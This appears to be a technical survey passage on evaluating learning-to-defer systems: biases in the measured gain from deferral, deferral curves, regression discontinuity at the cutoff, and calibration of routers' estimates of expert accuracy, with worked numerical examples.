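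The 30 answers matter because a language model that samples its output can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model and an expert each have a 50% chance of solving a problem. If an evaluator records one answer from each, there is a one-in-four chance that only the expert's is right, although deferring gains nothing on average. The opposite result is equally likely, so G is still correct on average. But the count of cases that only the expert gets right is too high, and so is the upper limit calculated from it. For one pair of models, Chen found that the share of problems that at least one of them solved varied from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answers he kept. Choosing the better model for each problem gained only 0.58 points. With models that sample, an evaluator should collect several answers per case and use the success rates.

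*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many reach similar accuracy, far below that of a router that always chooses correctly. More training data and larger networks helped only modestly. The paper's explanation is that these routers learn which models are good in general, but can't tell from the query alone which one will succeed on a particular hard question.

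### Which model to compare with

So far the comparison has been with the system's own model. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to switch off deferral in an existing system. It can mislead about whether the system was worth building, because many methods train the model and the router together. This training puts less weight on the model's errors in cases it is likely to defer. The model may therefore do badly on those cases, and the worse it does, the larger G becomes.

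In the chest X-ray results from Palomba and colleagues, the method of Cao, Mozannar and colleagues has a gain of 88.7 points at a target coverage of 80%, the largest in the table. Even if the expert was right on all the deferred scans, the model was right on at most 11.3% of them. The task has only two possible answers, so reversing the model's answers on those scans would have made at least 88.7% of them right. The whole system is right on only 63.2% of scans, and its model alone on 51.2%. Another system, Compare Confidence, trains its classifier without regard to the expert. Its gain is only 27.1 points, but the system is right on 89.9% of scans and its model alone on 84.2%.

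The remedy is to train a second model alone, on the same data and with the same architecture and training budget, and compare the system with that as well. The equation then needs another term, because the two models can also differ on the kept cases. If S is the accuracy of the model trained alone,

A − S = d(Q − S on deferred cases) + (1 − d)(R − S on kept cases).

Suppose a jointly trained system defers 30% of its inputs. The expert is right on 75% of these and the system's own model on 40%, so G is 35 points. A model trained alone would have been right on 70% of them, so the expert's advantage over that model is only five points. On the other 70% of inputs, the system's model is right 94% of the time and the model trained alone 96%. Compared with the model trained alone, the system gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on the deferred cases and loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on the rest, so its overall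 accuracy is only 0.1 points higher even though G is 35 points.

If the expert handles the deferred cases reliably, it can be sensible for a small network to concentrate on the others, so poor model performance on deferred cases isn't always a defect. The second term shows whether the model got better at the other cases.

### Weaker classifiers with more experts

With several experts, joint training can weaken the model on all inputs. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When More Experts Hurt*. They studied training losses that extend Mozannar and Sontag's approach to many experts, with a separate "defer" output for each. These losses reward the correct class and every expert who was right.

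At the optimum, Mozannar and Sontag's method divides each class's probability by 1 plus the expert's chance of being right. With several experts, it divides by 1 plus the sum of their chances. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.11. With ten such experts, they are 0.08 and 0.02. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.28 to less than 0.06, so a network that learns from limited data will confuse the two classes more often. Machine-learning researchers call this underfitting.

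Adding experts can make a deferral system less accurate, even though a router could in principle ignore them. One test by Liu and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% under one common loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% under another. The error rate also rose with human experts on two smaller image datasets. On one of them, Chaoyang, going from two experts to eight raised the error rate under the first loss from 1.3% to 3.4%, and the share of images the system kept rather than deferred fell from 54% to 41%. The classifier's own accuracy fell on all four datasets in the study.

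The proposed remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one of the correct experts for each training example, the one the network already scores highest, so the divisor never exceeds 2. With 20 dog experts, this reduced the error rate under the first loss from 48.0% to 41.3%.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* compares jointly trained classifiers with one trained alone, which shows how joint training affects the measured gain. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for a multi-expert version of Cao and colleagues' method, using simulated experts that largely duplicate one another. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

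| Experts | System | Its own classifier, all images | Classifier trained alone | System minus its own classifier | System minus classifier trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 91.0% | +2.9 | −5.0 |
| 16 | 82.7% | 77.2% | 91.1% | +5.5 | −8.4 |
| 32 | 78.3% | 68.0% | 90.8% | +10.3 | −12.5 |

As experts join, the system's overall accuracy falls by almost eight points, and an ordinary classifier with no experts would have been more accurate every time. The apparent benefit of deferral still grows in the fifth column, which compares the system with its own classifier, because that classifier gets worse faster than the system does.

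PiCCE's classifier did better in this test, with 88% to 90% accuracy, but its full system was right on only about 86% of images, so deferral lowered accuracy. The paper's proposed method trains the classifier with an ordinary classification loss and predicts each expert's correctness separately. Its classifier's accuracy was within 0.2 points of that of the classifier trained alone, and its system reached about 92% with 8, 16 or 32 experts.

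The two comparisons can also disagree in the other direction. On a dataset of forest types, with five other models as experts, the proposed method's system scored slightly below its own classifier but half a point above a classifier trained alone, which scored 92.9%. The system beat the classifier trained alone only because its own classifier was better.

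## Testing whether the boundary is in the right place

The average gain on deferred cases shows whether deferring them helped overall, but a system can have a positive average gain and still defer far too much or too little. Moving the cutoff slightly only changes who answers the cases next to it, while the average also includes all the cases far from the cutoff that the system would defer anyway.

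### Four bands of inputs

Suppose a router ranks inputs by how much they need the expert, and an evaluator divides the ranking into four equal bands.

| Band | Expert's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | +35 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| 3 | 85% | 88% | −3 |
| 4 | 80% | 97% | −17 |

The model alone would be right on 81.25% of all inputs. As the developer lowers the cutoff, the system defers one band after another. The marginal gain in the next table is the expert's advantage on the band the system has just started to defer.

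| Bands deferred | Queried accuracy | Average gain | Marginal gain | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35 | 35 | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 92.5% | 22.5 | 10 | 92.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 14 | −3 | 91.75% |
| All | 87.5% | 6.25 | −17 | 87.5% |

If queries are free, the system should defer bands 1 and 2. Only the marginal gain changes sign after band 2. A developer who chose the cutoff with the best queried accuracy would stop after band 1 and lose 2.5 points of overall accuracy. Average gain is also highest after band 1, and it is still positive when the system defers everything, even though the model is better than the expert on half of the inputs.

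The same holds for a continuous ranking. Let m(u) be the expert's advantage on inputs at position u, where 0 is the top of the ranking and 1 the bottom. If the system defers the top share d, its overall accuracy is the model's accuracy M plus all the advantages down to d:

A(d) = M + ∫₀ᵈ m(u) du.

The slope of A at d is the marginal gain, m(d). If each query costs c, the developer wants to maximise A(d) − cd, so the best cutoff is where m(d) has fallen to c. The average gain, G(d) = (A(d) − M)/d, has slope (m(d) − G(d))/d, so it falls whenever the marginal gain is below the average. In a good ranking, this is true almost from the start, and nothing in the average gain's curve marks the best cutoff.

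Now suppose each query carries a penalty of 12 points, or 0.12 of an error. After subtracting the penalties from overall accuracy, the system scores 87 if it defers only band 1, 86.5 with bands 1 and 2, 82.75 with three bands and 75.5 with all four. The best cutoff is now after band 1, because the expert's ten-point advantage in band 2 is smaller than the penalty. But the average gain over the first three bands is 14 points, which is still more than the penalty, so an evaluator who compared only those two numbers would approve of deferring all three. That system beats the model alone by 1.5 points but scores 4.25 points less than one with the best cutoff.

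Reporting more averages doesn't solve the problem, because the averages can be the same whether or not the system should defer a band. Suppose the system defers both bands, but the model is right on 47% of band 1 and 93% of band 2, instead of 60% and 80%. The model's accuracy on the deferred inputs is still 70%, so the average gain is still 22.5 points. Queried, retained and overall accuracy are all still 92.5%. But the expert is now three points less accurate than the model in band 2, and a system that kept that band would reach 93.25% overall accuracy.

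The loss from a misplaced boundary depends on the size of the advantage on the misrouted inputs. *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade* (2026), which is about routing between two sizes of a predictive model, states that an error in the predicted benefit matters only if it changes the decision, and that the loss is then the true net benefit of the better choice. Deferring band 3 when queries are free misroutes a quarter of the inputs and loses three points on them, which gives the 0.75-point drop in the table.

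Small misplacements of the boundary therefore lower the system's score only slightly. Suppose the expert's advantage shrinks by half a point with each extra percentage point of inputs deferred. A cutoff that defers 10 percentage points too many loses between zero and five points on those inputs, or 2.5 on average, which lowers the system's score by a quarter of a point. A cutoff that is 20 percentage points off lowers the score by one point.

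### The same problem in tests for discrimination

Economists faced this problem when they tried to detect discrimination by lenders and police. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in different groups. If police find contraband less often when they search black drivers than when they search white drivers, that suggests they search black drivers on weaker evidence.

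The test can fail even when officers treat everyone alike. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers, despite using the same threshold for both. The drivers they search are all far above the threshold, or *infra-marginal*, so the success rates don't show where the threshold is.

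Simoiu and her co-authors also constructed two situations that look identical in the data. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first situation, officers search red drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers whose risk is above 35%, so red drivers face discrimination. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers do. The rates match because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second situation. Based on the distributions the paper specifies, their standard deviation is about 18 percentage points, compared with 9 in the first.

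*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) writes the success rate as E[P | P > t], where P is a person's risk and t the threshold. This is the mean risk of everyone above the threshold, so it depends on the whole distribution above t. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example in which a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%, so the outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank holds the first group to a higher standard.

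A deferral system's cutoff can't be inferred from its average gain alone, just as a search threshold can't be inferred from the success rate of searches alone. Two hospitals using the same router and cutoff can have different average gains because one gets more of the scans on which radiologists have a large advantage. Queried accuracy is an even less direct guide to the cutoff. Officers in these models apply their threshold to the chance of finding contraband, and the success rate is the average of that chance across searches. A router should apply its cutoff to the difference between the expert's accuracy and the AI's, but queried accuracy averages only the expert's.

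In other respects, evaluating a deferral system is easier than studying police searches. Researchers can't see an officer's risk estimates or search threshold, so they have to infer both. Simoiu and colleagues did this with a statistical model for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, but Gaebler and Goel point out that the results of this approach are sensitive to the model's exact form. A router's score and cutoff are normally in the log. The evaluator also doesn't need a second group, because the marginal gain should equal a fixed value, the query cost.

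In the threshold model of Simoiu and colleagues, an officer who puts the chance of finding contraband at 30% is assumed to find it in 30% of such searches. That assumption doesn't carry over to routers, because a router's score may be a poor guide to the expert's advantage. Locating the cutoff on the score's scale therefore doesn't show how large the advantage is at that point.

Gaebler and Goel proved that if one group has both a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate, the bank is holding it to a higher threshold, provided (roughly) that good and bad risks are equally hard to tell apart in both groups. By analogy, if one hospital defers fewer scans than another and gains more on each, its boundary is probably stricter. But the test can fail when the condition doesn't hold. In one of their examples, a single 50% threshold gives lending rates of 50% and 38% and repayment rates of 62%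 and 67%, which would wrongly suggest a double standard. Even when the test works, it only ranks the two thresholds, so both hospitals could still be deferring too much.

### Sweeping the cutoff

If a test set has both the model's and the expert's answer to every input, an evaluator can try every cutoff. The usual way is to sort the inputs by router score, defer progressively more of them from the top, and plot overall accuracy A against the deferral rate d. The slope of this *deferral curve* is the marginal gain. If queries are free, the best cutoff is at the curve's peak. If each query costs c, the best cutoff is where the slope has dropped to c, which is the peak of A − cd.

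Random deferral gives a reference line for the curve, running straight from the model's accuracy to the expert's. In the four-band example, the line runs from 81.25% to 87.5%. At a deferral rate of one half, random deferral reaches 84.4% accuracy and the router reaches 92.5%.

The other line belongs to an oracle that knows in advance who will be right. It first defers the inputs that only the expert gets right, and each of them adds a correct answer. The line is then flat while the oracle defers inputs that the expert and the model both get right or both get wrong. It falls at the end, when the oracle defers the inputs that only the model gets right. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the smaller model makes every mistake the larger one makes, in which case the line never falls. That assumption doesn't always hold. In the trial-reading test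 from the previous section, the small model got many prompts right that the larger one got wrong.

The height of the oracle line depends on how much the expert's and the model's mistakes overlap. If they overlap as much as possible in each of the four bands, the oracle peaks at 92.5% after deferring 11.25% of inputs. If they are independent within each band, it peaks at 98.4% after deferring about 17%. A router that can only tell which band an input belongs to can't exceed 92.5% in either case. So a system may be unable to close its gap with the oracle, and the gap isn't evidence that the cutoff is wrong.

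Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, did so for a router between two sizes of the language model LLaMA-2. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the area was 0.554 for their method, 0.541 for the usual confidence rule and 0.529 for random deferral. They warn that the size of these areas mostly reflects the accuracies of the two models. Their method also had to defer only 12.5% of questions to match the accuracy that the confidence rule reached by deferring 20%, which is an easier comparison to interpret. Both comparisons measure how well the router ranks inputs. The area covers all possible cutoffs, so it doesn't depend on which one the developer uses.

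The best deferral rate can differ a lot between tasks that look alike. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a chain of three models that look for different types of false statements in text. Each model passes the items it is least confident about to the next. For three types, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false statements) peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of items to the second. For another type, deferring at any of the tested rates made the system less accurate.

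The peak accuracy found this way also tends to be too high, because the evaluator picks the cutoff that happened to do best on that sample. Choosing the cutoff on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another gives a fairer figure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports a related problem with a system that stops AI agents early when they seem bound to fail. The researchers set its thresholds on validation data to keep recall above a chosen floor, but on the test data, recall fell below the floor in up to 12 of 20 runs. The thresholds were about right on average, but individual runs varied around the target. Aiming two percentage points above the floor reduced the failures to at most four in 20.

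Sweeping the cutoff can't repair a bad ranking. Suppose the router in the four-band example confuses bands 2 and 3, and defers band 1 first, then band 3, then band 2. Overall accuracy is 90% after deferring band 1, 89.25% after adding band 3, 91.75% after adding band 2, and 87.5% when every band is deferred. Neither peak reaches the 92.5% that a correct ranking would allow. An evaluator who looked only at the cases around the first peak would find that the expert had a 35-point advantage on one side of the cutoff and a three-point disadvantage on the other, and would conclude that the boundary was in the right place. The sweep shows the second peak, but it can't show that a better ranking exists. *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation* proves that if a score ranks inputs that shouldn't go to the expert above inputs that should, every cutoff does worse than a correct ranking would allow.

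### Does a sorted test set describe a real system?

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, object to making curves by sorting the test inputs by score. Sorting requires the scores of all test inputs, but a real system usually has to decide about each case as it arrives. With sorting, whether a given scan goes to the expert depends on which other scans are in the test set.

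Setting the cutoff in advance, on validation data, removes most of this problem. The system can then decide about each case alone, and the evaluator plots the deferral rate that the cutoff actually produces on the test data. Palomba and colleagues set their cutoffs this way. In their tests on galaxy images, one system deferred based only on the model's uncertainty. With cutoffs meant to defer 70%, 80% and 90% of images, its overall accuracy was 74.3% each time, the same as when it deferred every image. This is probably because many images had the same score, so no cutoff could separate them. Sorting the test set and breaking ties at random would have produced points on the curve that the system can't reach.

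Sorting is realistic for some services. A screening clinic that reads the day's scans overnight could rank them and give the top 30% to radiologists. The cutoff would then vary slightly from day to day, and on a day with many difficult scans the model would have to answer some that it would normally defer.

Zhang and colleagues' second objection is harder to get around. They trained their own method twice on a set of pathology images, once so that the model would answer 60% of cases alone and once so that it would answer 20%. The two trained systems gave quite different curves, so a researcher could publish whichever looked better and make the method seem more reliable than it is. To prevent this, they train a separate system for each workload and plot each system only at its own workload.

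This objection matters most in comparisons between training methods. An evaluator with one finished system wants to know what would happen if only the cutoff moved, and the curve for that system shows this. It doesn't show how well the system could perform if the developer retrained it for a different workload. That performance could be considerably better if the model and the router learn together.

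### Looking only at cases near the cutoff

A full curve requires the expert's answer on every test input, including those the system would keep, which is expensive when the expert is a radiologist rather than another model. A log that includes the model's own answers on deferred cases is enough for a partial test. The evaluator sorts the deferred cases by router score, divides them into bins, and calculates the average gain in each. If the gain in the lowest-scoring bin is clearly below the query cost, the system defers too much.

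In the four-band example, if queries are free, a system that defers three bands would show gains of 35, 10 and −3 points in three equal bins. The average gain of 14 points hides the loss in the last bin.

The opposite mistake is harder to detect, because the experts haven't answered the cases just below the cutoff. The clinic could ask its radiologists to read a random sample of those scans as well, without telling them which ones the system had kept. A few hundred extra readings cost far less than reading every scan in the test set.

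The bins must be narrow enough to describe the boundary but contain enough cases to measure the gain. A bin that covers all of bands 2 and 3 has an average gain of 3.5 points, which hides the change of sign in the middle. Now suppose a bin has 300 cases, and exactly one of the expert and the model is right on a fifth of them. If the measured gain is five points, its 95% interval runs from about zero to ten. That rules out a marginal gain of −15 points, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a query cost of 0.02 from one of 0.08.

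### Regression discontinuity

Sometimes an auditor has only the final answers, without the model's answers on deferred cases or the experts' answers on the rest. Palomba and colleagues show that the auditor can still estimate the marginal gain with regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. In a deferral system, these cases have nearly the same score, but the model answers those below the cutoff and the expert answers those above it, so any sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff is the effect of changing who answers.

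Suppose a clinic's final answers are right on 84% of scans just below the cutoff and 89% of scans just above it. The radiologists' advantage at the boundary is about five percentage points, or 0.05. If a query costs 0.05, the boundary is in the right place. If it costs 0.12, the clinic should raise the cutoff and defer less, and if queries are free, it should lower the cutoff and defer more.

Accuracy may change with the score even within a narrow window, so the analyst fits a line to the cases on each side of the cutoff, giving the closest cases the most weight, and measures the gap between the two lines there. Palomba and colleagues did this for the deferral systems described in the previous section. The table shows their results on simulated data for the most accurate system. The last column is a check on the method, calculated from the overall accuracies at the deferral rates ten percentage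 points higher and lower.

| Target deferral rate | Overall accuracy | Average gain | Estimated gain at the cutoff | Slope of the accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.1% | 39.6 | 47.9 | 41 |
| 40% | 85.3% | 40.6 | 48.5 | 39 |
| 50% | 89.2% | 40.6 | 28.8 | 24 |
| 60% | 90.0% | 35.3 | −34.5 | −8 |
| 80% | 84.6% | 19.9 | −35.6 | −34 |

At a deferral rate of 80% (20% coverage), deferring raises accuracy on the deferred cases by an average of 19.9 points. At the cutoff, though, the expert is 35.6 points less accurate than the model, so the system should defer much less. The average gain remains positive even when the system defers everything, as in the four-band example. The estimated gain at the cutoff turns negative between deferral rates of 50% and 60%, and overall accuracy is highest at 60%.

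The method did worst close to the best cutoff, where Palomba and colleagues expected the estimate to be near zero. At deferral rates of 50% and 60%, the estimates are 28.8 and −34.5 points, and neither is significant under their strict standard for multiple tests. The p-value at 60% implies a standard error of about 18 points, compared with about four at 80%, so the 60% estimate is compatible with anything from no difference to a very large disadvantage. The lack of significance therefore isn't evidence that the true gain is near zero. The slope of the accuracy curve, which is −8 points, is probably a better guide.

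The simulated test set has 10,000 cases, and the real ones are smaller. For the best system on the CIFAR-10H photographs, the estimated gain at a deferral rate of 10% is 26 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 49 points, judging by the p-value. Most results on real data were similarly inconclusive. One exception was a hate-speech detector that deferred 10% of its texts. The expert's advantage at the cutoff was 34.8 points, which suggests that the detector should defer more. Its overall accuracy did rise, from 90.8% to 93.0%, when it deferred 30%.

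The method needs a lot of data. If accuracy is about 80% on both sides of the cutoff, measuring the difference to within five points takes roughly 500 cases on each side using simple averages, and about four times as many when fitting a line on each side. All of these cases have to be close to the cutoff, and the chest X-ray test set has only about 880 scans in total. When the model's answers on deferred cases are available, comparing the expert and the model on the same cases is usually more precise.

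Regression discontinuity also depends on an assumption, continuity. If the model answered every case, its accuracy would have to change smoothly with the score as the score passes the cutoff, and the same must be true of the expert. Palomba and colleagues consider this likely for the model. The expert might break the assumption by trying harder on cases that the system has deferred. Nobody can check continuity directly, since each side of the cutoff has answers from only one of the two, but the analyst can look for signs that it is false:

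- The number of cases shouldn't jump at the cutoff. A pile-up on one side suggests that something other than the nature of the cases is affecting the scores.
- Features that existed before the decision, such as a patient's age, shouldn't jump either.
- There should usually be no jump at a fake cutoff, placed where the same party answers on both sides.

The galaxy images failed two of these checks. The number of images jumped at most of the cutoffs, and the researchers found significant effects at fake cutoffs. They trace both problems to the router's scores, which are so concentrated around one value that a tiny change in score can go with a large change in accuracy. For the best system, the estimated gain at a deferral rate of 40% is −23 points, while the slope of the accuracy curve there is about −12. Both figures indicate that the system defers too many images, but the first may be twice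 the true size.

A single cutoff also gives an estimate at only one score, so a jump showing that a clinic defers too much doesn't show how far to raise the cutoff. Palomba and colleagues suggest using batches of data in which similar experts and the same model worked with different cutoffs, for example because some moderators had a larger workload than others. If the model's accuracy varies with the score in a similar way across batches, an analyst can estimate the expert's advantage at every score between the lowest and highest cutoffs and look for the score where it equals the query cost.

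## Checking the predicted chance that the expert is right

When a router decides by comparing estimated probabilities, an evaluator can test the estimates as well as the decisions. Errors in the estimates can explain why the boundary for deferral is in the wrong place. For instance, if a clinic's router defers too many scans, its estimates of accuracy may be too high for the radiologists or too low for the model.

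One case is weak evidence of whether a prediction of 80% was accurate, because the expert is either right or wrong. The evaluator therefore groups cases with similar predictions and checks how often the expert was right in each group.

### Expected calibration error

Suppose an expert has answered 1,000 test cases, and the evaluator sorts them into three bins by the router's prediction.

| Predicted chance | Cases | Mean prediction | Expert right | Gap |
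|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 200 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 60% to 80% | 300 | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| 80% or more | 500 | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots observed accuracy against mean prediction, one point per bin. With perfect calibration, all points lie on the diagonal. Here the router underestimates the expert in the two lower bins and overestimates the expert in the top one.

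*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula as

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the observed accuracy and conf(b) is the mean prediction. In the example, ECE is 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.3 points.

The formula uses absolute values because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. Over all 1,000 cases, the mean prediction of 76.0% nearly matches the expert's accuracy of 76.3%, even though ECE is 6.3 points. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, so ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Merging the top two bins would lower it to 4.5 points. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that its own ten-bin estimates also depend on the bins.

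Small samples raise ECE. Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples sorts its 300 deferred scans into ten bins of 30, and its radiologists have a 90% chance of being right on each scan. Even if the router predicted that chance exactly, random variation would produce an ECE of about four points.

Predictions with a high ECE can still be useful. The rheumatology paper tested the probabilities that models attach to their own answers. Many cascades use these probabilities as a router score. On one set of questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 33 points, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Sol. But Microsoft-Decision-1 still tended to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81. A developer could keep that ranking and correct the probabilities.

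### Impossible probabilities from the softmax loss

Researchers began to test routers this way because of a flaw in Mozannar and Sontag's training loss. At the optimum, the network's "defer" output is e/(1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right, so the output should never exceed 0.5. But the softmax function only makes the outputs sum to one, so the "defer" output can be higher than 0.5, which converts to a chance of more than 100%.

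Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated chance that the expert was right exceeded 100% on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images.

They suggest a reason training overshoots. Suppose the expert is always right and the model can only guess between two classes. The optimal outputs are 0.25 for each class and 0.5 for "defer", a surprisingly weak preference for a perfect expert over a useless model. A network that outputs almost 1 for "defer" makes the same correct decision, and training may often produce such a network.

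Rounding predicted chances above 100% down to 100% gave an ECE of 7.58 points, which seems too low. If the expert was never more than 75% likely to be right, the images with rounded predictions should alone contribute about ten points (0.394 × 25), so the two results may come from different runs.

Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all method had an ECE of 3.01 points. It passes each output through its own logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the network's raw score, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The method trains the "defer" output as an ordinary yes-or-no prediction of whether the expert was right, so its optimum is e and needs no conversion. However, the class outputs no longer have to sum to one, so they don't form a full set of class probabilities.

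They also used the softmax "defer" output as a probability without converting it, and measured an ECE of 37.15 points, compared with 3.32 for the converted output and 1.68 for one-vs-all. In this test, the expert was always right on seven of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. On those seven classes, the ideal output is 0.5 but the expert's accuracy is 100%, which alone implies an ECE of 35 points.

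On photographs of skin lesions, the distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error rates was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for softmax. This distance is weaker evidence than ECE, because shuffling the predictions among the photographs would not change it.

### A softmax that works

Cao and colleagues proved that the problem affects every loss in this family that treats the "defer" output like one more class, whether or not it uses softmax. The class probabilities must sum to one and the expert's chance of being right is separate from them, but these symmetric losses fit them all into one distribution.

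Their alternative treats the two differently. Let a be the exponential of the highest class score, b the sum of the exponentials of the other class scores, and d the exponential of the "defer" score. The estimates are

top class: a/(a + b)

expert: d/(d + b).

The top class's probability is a/(a + b) and the expert's estimated chance of being right is d/(d + b), so neither can exceed 1. The expert's chance is higher exactly when d is greater than a, so the router can still decide by comparing those two scores. If a is 7, b is 3 and d is 12, the top class has a probability of 70% and the expert has an estimated 80% chance of being right.

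The table gives some of their ECE results, in percentage points. The symmetric one-vs-all variant has the same theoretical flaw as the original softmax. For both methods, they rounded impossible values to the nearest valid one.

| Test | Original softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, expert 94% right on 20 classes | 4.86 | 5.15 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
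| CIFAR-100, expert 75% right on 60 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H photographs | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |

The original softmax did much worse in three of the four tests. The flaw that Cao and colleagues identified can't fully explain this, because the symmetric one-vs-all method has the same flaw and did about as well as Verma and Nalisnick's method on the last two datasets. The asymmetric softmax had the lowest error in three tests, but its lead on hate speech was smaller than the standard error.

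The methods also differed in how often they deferred. With an expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 classes, the original softmax system deferred 60% of images and the asymmetric one only 15%, though their error rates were similar, at 18.7% and 19.3%. The softmax system may have deferred more because it overestimated the expert, but the two methods also train their classifiers differently, which could contribute to the gap.

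### When one expert's error affects another's estimate

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both the softmax and one-vs-all methods to several experts. If t_j is the softmax output for deferring to expert j, the estimate of that expert's chance of being right is

t_j / (1 − (t_1 + t_2 + …)).

Every expert's output appears in the denominator, so an error in one output changes the estimates for all experts. Suppose expert 1 has a 60% chance of being right and expert 2 has a 40% chance. The ideal outputs are 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing each by the denominator, 0.50, gives the correct chances. If the output for expert 1 is 0.40 instead, the denominator falls to 0.40. The estimate for expert 1 then rises to 100%, and the estimate for expert 2 rises to 50% even though its output hasn't changed.

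The researchers tested this with four simulated experts on CIFAR-10. One always guessed, while the other three became more accurate with each run. The calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy under softmax, but hardly changed under one-vs-all, which estimates each expert separately.

Another test used between 4 and 20 copies of the same simulated expert. The average ECE was about 2 points for one-vs-all and 4.5 for softmax. The one-vs-all system was also more accurate with few experts, but with 20 the softmax system was more accurate despite its worse calibration.

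### Newer methods

Two 2026 papers change the training losses again. Liu and colleagues propose PiCCE, which rewards only one correct expert per training example. They prove that it can recover the accuracy of the best expert on each input. The proof doesn't cover the other experts, whose outputs may not match their chance of being right. In the one-vs-all version, the output for the second-ranked expert tends towards the chance that this expert is right while the first is wrong. If two experts make independent errors and are right 80% and 70% of the time, the second output tends towards 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. A clinic that relied on this output when its best reader was off duty would estimate the second reader's accuracy at about 14% instead of 70%.

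*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* also criticises the earlier remedies. With the asymmetric softmax, errors in predicting the experts disrupt the classifier's training, and adding experts makes this worse. With one-vs-all, the model's class probabilities may not be valid, which matters because the router compares them with the expert's estimated chance of being right. The paper's own method predicts each expert's correctness separately. It avoids both problems, and at the optimum all of its outputs are correct probabilities.

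Both papers mainly report accuracy rather than calibration error. Their results show that the newer methods produce more accurate systems, but an evaluator who wants to rely on the predicted probabilities should still measure their ECE.

### Testing only the queried cases

The calibration tests above used the expert's answer to every test case, but a working system's log has the expert's answers only for the cases the router deferred. If the model in the three-bin example has an 80% chance of being right on every case, and queries are free, the router defers only the 500 cases in the top bin. The reliability diagram then shrinks to one point, with a mean prediction of 90% and an accuracy of 84%. The router appears to overestimate the expert, but the diagram is missing the two bins where it underestimates the expert.

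When the router overestimates the chance that the expert is right, it tends to query the expert, and the answer can reveal the error. Underestimates are harder to detect because they tend to prevent that query. Reweighting the log can't make up for the missing answers if the router never queries such cases.

If the model's accuracy varies between cases, some low predictions also lead to queries, because the expert may still be more accurate than the model where the model is very weak. But these cases are unusually hard for the model, and perhaps for the expert too, so they don't show whether low predictions are accurate in general.

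Selective feedback can affect estimates of the model's accuracy too. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a system uses expert feedback to learn how often its language model is right, but the feedback arrives late and only for some cases. The paper evaluates this learning by regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy, rather than by calibration error.

### Overestimating the chosen expert

Selection also distorts the predictions for the cases that remain. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time. The router's estimate for each is either 70% or 90%, with equal probability and independently of the other. The estimates are correct on average. But the router picks the expert with the higher estimate, which is 90% three times out of four and 70% otherwise. Its average estimate for the chosen expert is therefore 85%, while queried accuracy is 80%.

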